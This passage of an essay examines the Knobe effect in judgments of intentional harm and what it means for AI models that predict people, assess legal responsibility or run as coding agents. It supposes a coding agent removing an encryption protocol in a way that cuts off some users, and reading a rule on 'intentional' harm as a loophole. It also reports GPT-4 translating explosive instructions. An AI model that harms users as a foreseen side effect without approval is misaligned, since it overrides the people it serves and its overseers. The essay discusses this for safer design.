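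The trouble comes from the word "intentionally", which the Code defines as "purposely". The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* uses "intentionally" instead of "purposely", and defines it as having a result as one's conscious object. A Pennsylvania juror therefore hears a familiar word that most people would apply to the chairman, even though he doesn't meet the statute's definition.

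This mismatch affects the verdict only for some offenses. Under the Code, recklessness is enough when a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, and knowledge is normally enough when a statute says "wilfully". Calling the chairman's harm intentional doesn't affect his guilt in those cases, but it does when the offense requires purpose, because it attributes to him a purpose he didn't have.

### Do judges use the word differently?

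People with legal training also show the asymmetry, which suggests that it is not just a beginner's mistake. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, gave both chairman cases to 36 professional French judges with an average of almost 17 years' experience. Of these judges, 86% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and 11% said he helped it intentionally. In a separate survey of 59 French lawyers, the figures were 59% and 21%.

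A developer who replaced ordinary raters with judges would probably get the same asymmetry, at least if they were asked the same question. But the survey doesn't show how judges decide cases, because it was small, only about a third of the judges contacted took part, and nobody asked them to answer as if they were in court. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde suggest asking judges which concept of intention they endorse. Judges whose answers about the chairman contradicted that concept would be making an error by their own standard.

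Expert agreement also means different things under different laws. Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, point out that German criminal law recognizes forms of intent that cover harms the agent foresees but doesn't desire. A German lawyer who calls the chairman's harm intentional may therefore be applying the law correctly, while an American lawyer who gives the same answer under the Code is misapplying it.

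In Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde's second experiment, another 32 judges read about a mayor who builds a highway without caring about the environment. They rated the intentionality of the harm 3.33 out of 7 when the construction temporarily disturbed some animals, and 5.18 when it killed them. This difference is harder to defend, because the mayor breaks the same norm in both versions. If severity itself raises the ratings, whether someone breaks a vase intentionally could depend on how much the vase is worth.

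Later studies make this less worrying. Prochownik and colleagues repeated the highway story with 80 law students and found a smaller difference, which was no longer reliable when they excluded five students who thought the milder version involved no harm. They then wrote four stories in which both versions were clearly harmful. Severity had no reliable effect on the intentionality ratings of 194 law students or 200 other people. The students saw only a small difference in harm between the versions (5.44 against 5.75 out of 7), but *How Much Harm Does It Take?* (2025) reports that the effect was still absent when this difference was larger. The judges may have been responding mainly to whether there was any real harm, which would make their result another instance of the Knobe effect.

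The evidence on whether expertise protects against other moral influences is mixed. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020) found that gruesome descriptions of harm swayed criminal judges and attorneys less than other people. But in five experiments with 1,446 participants, Strohmaier and Kneer, in *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, found that people thought directors of bad character caused a harmful side effect more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than directors of good character. Legal professionals did the same. A developer therefore can't remove moral influence just by replacing "intentionally" with legal terms such as "knowingly" or "recklessly".

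### Assessing someone's responsibility

The emotion account supports correcting the judgment. If people call the harm intentional because they are angry or want to blame someone, the model should instead base its answer on what the chairman knew and was trying to do. The developer could test whether it does by adding gruesome details, or facts about his private life, that are irrelevant to his knowledge and aims. If the answer changes, the model is biased, whichever account is correct.

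On the pragmatic account, the developer only needs to change the question so that the model can choose among the Code's categories. Its answer can then avoid excusing the chairman without calling the harm intentional.

Under the norm account, the model can infer an attitude from a breach, but it should not count the attitude twice. In the earlier made-up example, approving the harmful program raised the probability that the chairman disregards the environment from 0.2 to 0.53. Suppose one model writes this estimate into a case summary, and a second model reads both the summary and the record of the approval. If the second model treats them as independent evidence, it will multiply the odds by 4.5 again and arrive at 0.84, although the summary added no new evidence. If the chairman has said that he doesn't care, and the assessor believes him, the assessor can infer even less from the approval.

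People may also count the same harm twice. Kupfer et al. describe research by Kneer and Machery in which people who read about severe harm judged the person who caused it to be more careless, and also imposed stiffer penalties for the same level of perceived carelessness. The stiffer penalties aren't necessarily a mistake, since the law can consider severity when setting a punishment. But a model should use severity both as evidence about the defendant's mind and as a reason for a harsher penalty only if it has justified each use.

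If the ordinary concept is asymmetric, the model should translate it into the Code's terms. A witness who says that the chairman "intentionally polluted the river" would be using the word correctly, but a model preparing a case summary under the Code should record this as a claim about knowledge unless the witness adds that the chairman wanted the pollution. Some philosophers and legal scholars would change the law to fit the ordinary concept. A model can't make that change on its own, and should apply the law the court will apply.

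Which mistake is worse depends on the setting. In a criminal case, preserving an unsound judgment is usually worse than correcting a sound one, because a defendant could be punished for a purpose he never had. Jurors who use "intentional" in different senses could also treat similar defendants differently. In ordinary conversation, correcting a sound judgment may be worse, because "not intentionally" can sound like an excuse. Describing what the person knew and wanted largely avoids both mistakes.

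### An agent that foresees harm

The third use concerns what a model does rather than what it says about other people. Suppose a company tells a coding agent, a model that can change software on its own, to speed up an online service. The agent finds that removing an old encryption protocol would make the service faster, but that 2% of users have devices that can't connect without it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of intention that applies directly to this case. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if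 he were sure to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were sure to burn anyway.

Suppose the coding agent values the extra speed at 10 and the loss of users at 0. The table compares removing the protocol with keeping it when one of the two outcomes will happen whatever the agent does.

| Outcome that is certain either way | Value of removing the protocol | Value of leaving it alone | Intended? |
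|---|---|---|---|
| The service becomes faster | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Some users lose access | 10 | 0 | No |

The agent therefore intends the speed but not the loss of access. The verdict would be the same even if the agent minded losing the users and valued that loss at −3. Removing the protocol would then be worth 7, while leaving it alone would be worth 10 if the speed were certain either way, and −3 if the loss of access were certain either way. The definition doesn't distinguish an agent that regrets the harm from one that is indifferent to it, though most people do.

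The answer changes if the agent welcomes the harm even slightly. If it values losing the users at +1, perhaps because they file many complaints, removing the protocol is worth 11. Guaranteeing the speed brings the alternative only to 10, so the alternative is just as good only if it also guarantees losing the users. For agents with several reasons, Ward and colleagues count every outcome in the smallest set that passes the test, so the agent now intends both. This calculation applies their definition but is not one of their examples.

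Whether the agent intends the harm also depends on how the harm happens. If the service became faster because the excluded users stopped sending requests, cutting them off would be a means, and the agent would intend it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to something it values. So a developer who leaves users out of the agent's goals, even by accident, also prevents it from intending to harm them, unless harming them helps with a goal it does have.

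### Would a symmetric definition excuse the harm?

If an agent's rule were "never intentionally harm users" and it used this definition of intention, it could cut off 2% of users without breaking the rule, as long as it gained nothing from doing so. Ward and colleagues don't propose such a rule. They distinguish their notion of intention from intentional action and from indirect intent, a legal notion that also covers almost certain side effects.

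If the rule used the ordinary concept, it would stop an indifferent agent, but it would still have a loophole, because people are much less likely to call a harm intentional when the agent regrets it. An agent with the same concept might decide that it could cut off the users as long as it regretted doing so. Nobody has tested this, but a developer has no reason to take the risk.

The rule could be written without the word "intentional": "If you foresee that a change will harm users, or that there is a substantial risk of this, look for another way. If there isn't one, tell the person in charge and get approval before going ahead." This covers knowledge and recklessness as the Code defines them. It also covers an agent that harms users on purpose, because it applies regardless of the agent's aim. The coding agent would have to consider keeping the old protocol for the devices that need it,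 and ask before removing it.

People can agree on this rule while disagreeing about whether the harm would be intentional. They still have to decide what counts as harm and which risks are substantial. If the threshold is too low, the agent will constantly ask for permission, since almost any software change inconveniences somebody. A rule about *foreseen* harm also gives the agent an incentive not to look for harm. The Code's category of negligence suggests fixing this by requiring reasonable checks, such as finding out who uses the protocol before removing it.

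The formal definition remains useful for testing whether an agent cares about users. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a user who may be having a heart attack asks GPT-4 about taking aspirin, and the model tells the user to call for help. When the user adds that an ambulance is on the way, GPT-4 answers the question about aspirin. The response changed once help was guaranteed, so the purpose of the first response was to get help. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applied this kind of test to helpful and harmless behavior in many models, and the largest ones scored almost perfectly.

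A developer could do the same with a coding agent that has declined to remove the protocol, by telling it that those users will lose access next week whatever it does. If it then removes the protocol, it had probably declined for their sake. The test can mislead, though. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably drew attention to what the text was about, yet the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user.

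Each account can support a rule based on foresight. On the emotion account, such a rule keeps a wish to blame from affecting what the agent may do. On the pragmatic account, the agent's reports should say "I knew this would cut off some users", because "I didn't do it intentionally" would sound like an excuse. On the norm account, a breach is also evidence that the agent gives little weight to users, so the developer should look for the same disregard in its other work. If the ordinary concept is asymmetric, people will probably call the loss of access intentional, and the company shouldn't expect the formal definition to satisfy them.

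### Comparing the two mistakes

Let *q* be the probability that the ordinary judgment is sound, *C* the cost of correcting it if it is sound, and *P* the cost of preserving it if it is not. By the same algebra as in error management theory, correcting it is better on average when

*q* < *P* / (*P* + *C*)

For predicting people, *P* is close to zero, so correction is almost never worthwhile. In a criminal case, preserving an unsound judgment might be nine times as bad as correcting a sound one, so the developer should correct it unless *q* is above 90%. In a conversation with someone the chairman harmed, the two errors might be equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. These ratios are only illustrative, but they show why one developer could reasonably preserve the asymmetry in one product and correct it in another. For governing an agent, a rule about foreseen harm means either error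 would do little harm, so *q* hardly matters.

The table gives the inferred advice for each use, followed by the cost of each mistake.

| | Predicting people | Assessing responsibility | Governing an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion or blame | Keep the human gap; expect anger to widen it | Correct the judgment | Restrict foreseen harm, whatever the aim |
| Pragmatic | Keep it; use the wording people will face | Ask about purpose and knowledge separately | Report what the agent knew |
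| Norm | Keep it; model local norms and known attitudes | Count each piece of evidence once | Treat a breach as evidence of disregard |
| Concept | Keep it, including the effect of regret | Translate into the legal category | Leave "intentionally" out of the rule |
| Cost of correcting a sound judgment | Wrong forecasts | Seeming to excuse the person | Foreseen harm goes ahead, if the rule depends on intention |
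| Cost of preserving an unsound one | Almost none | Blame for a purpose the person lacked | Harm goes ahead with regret, if the rule depends on intention |
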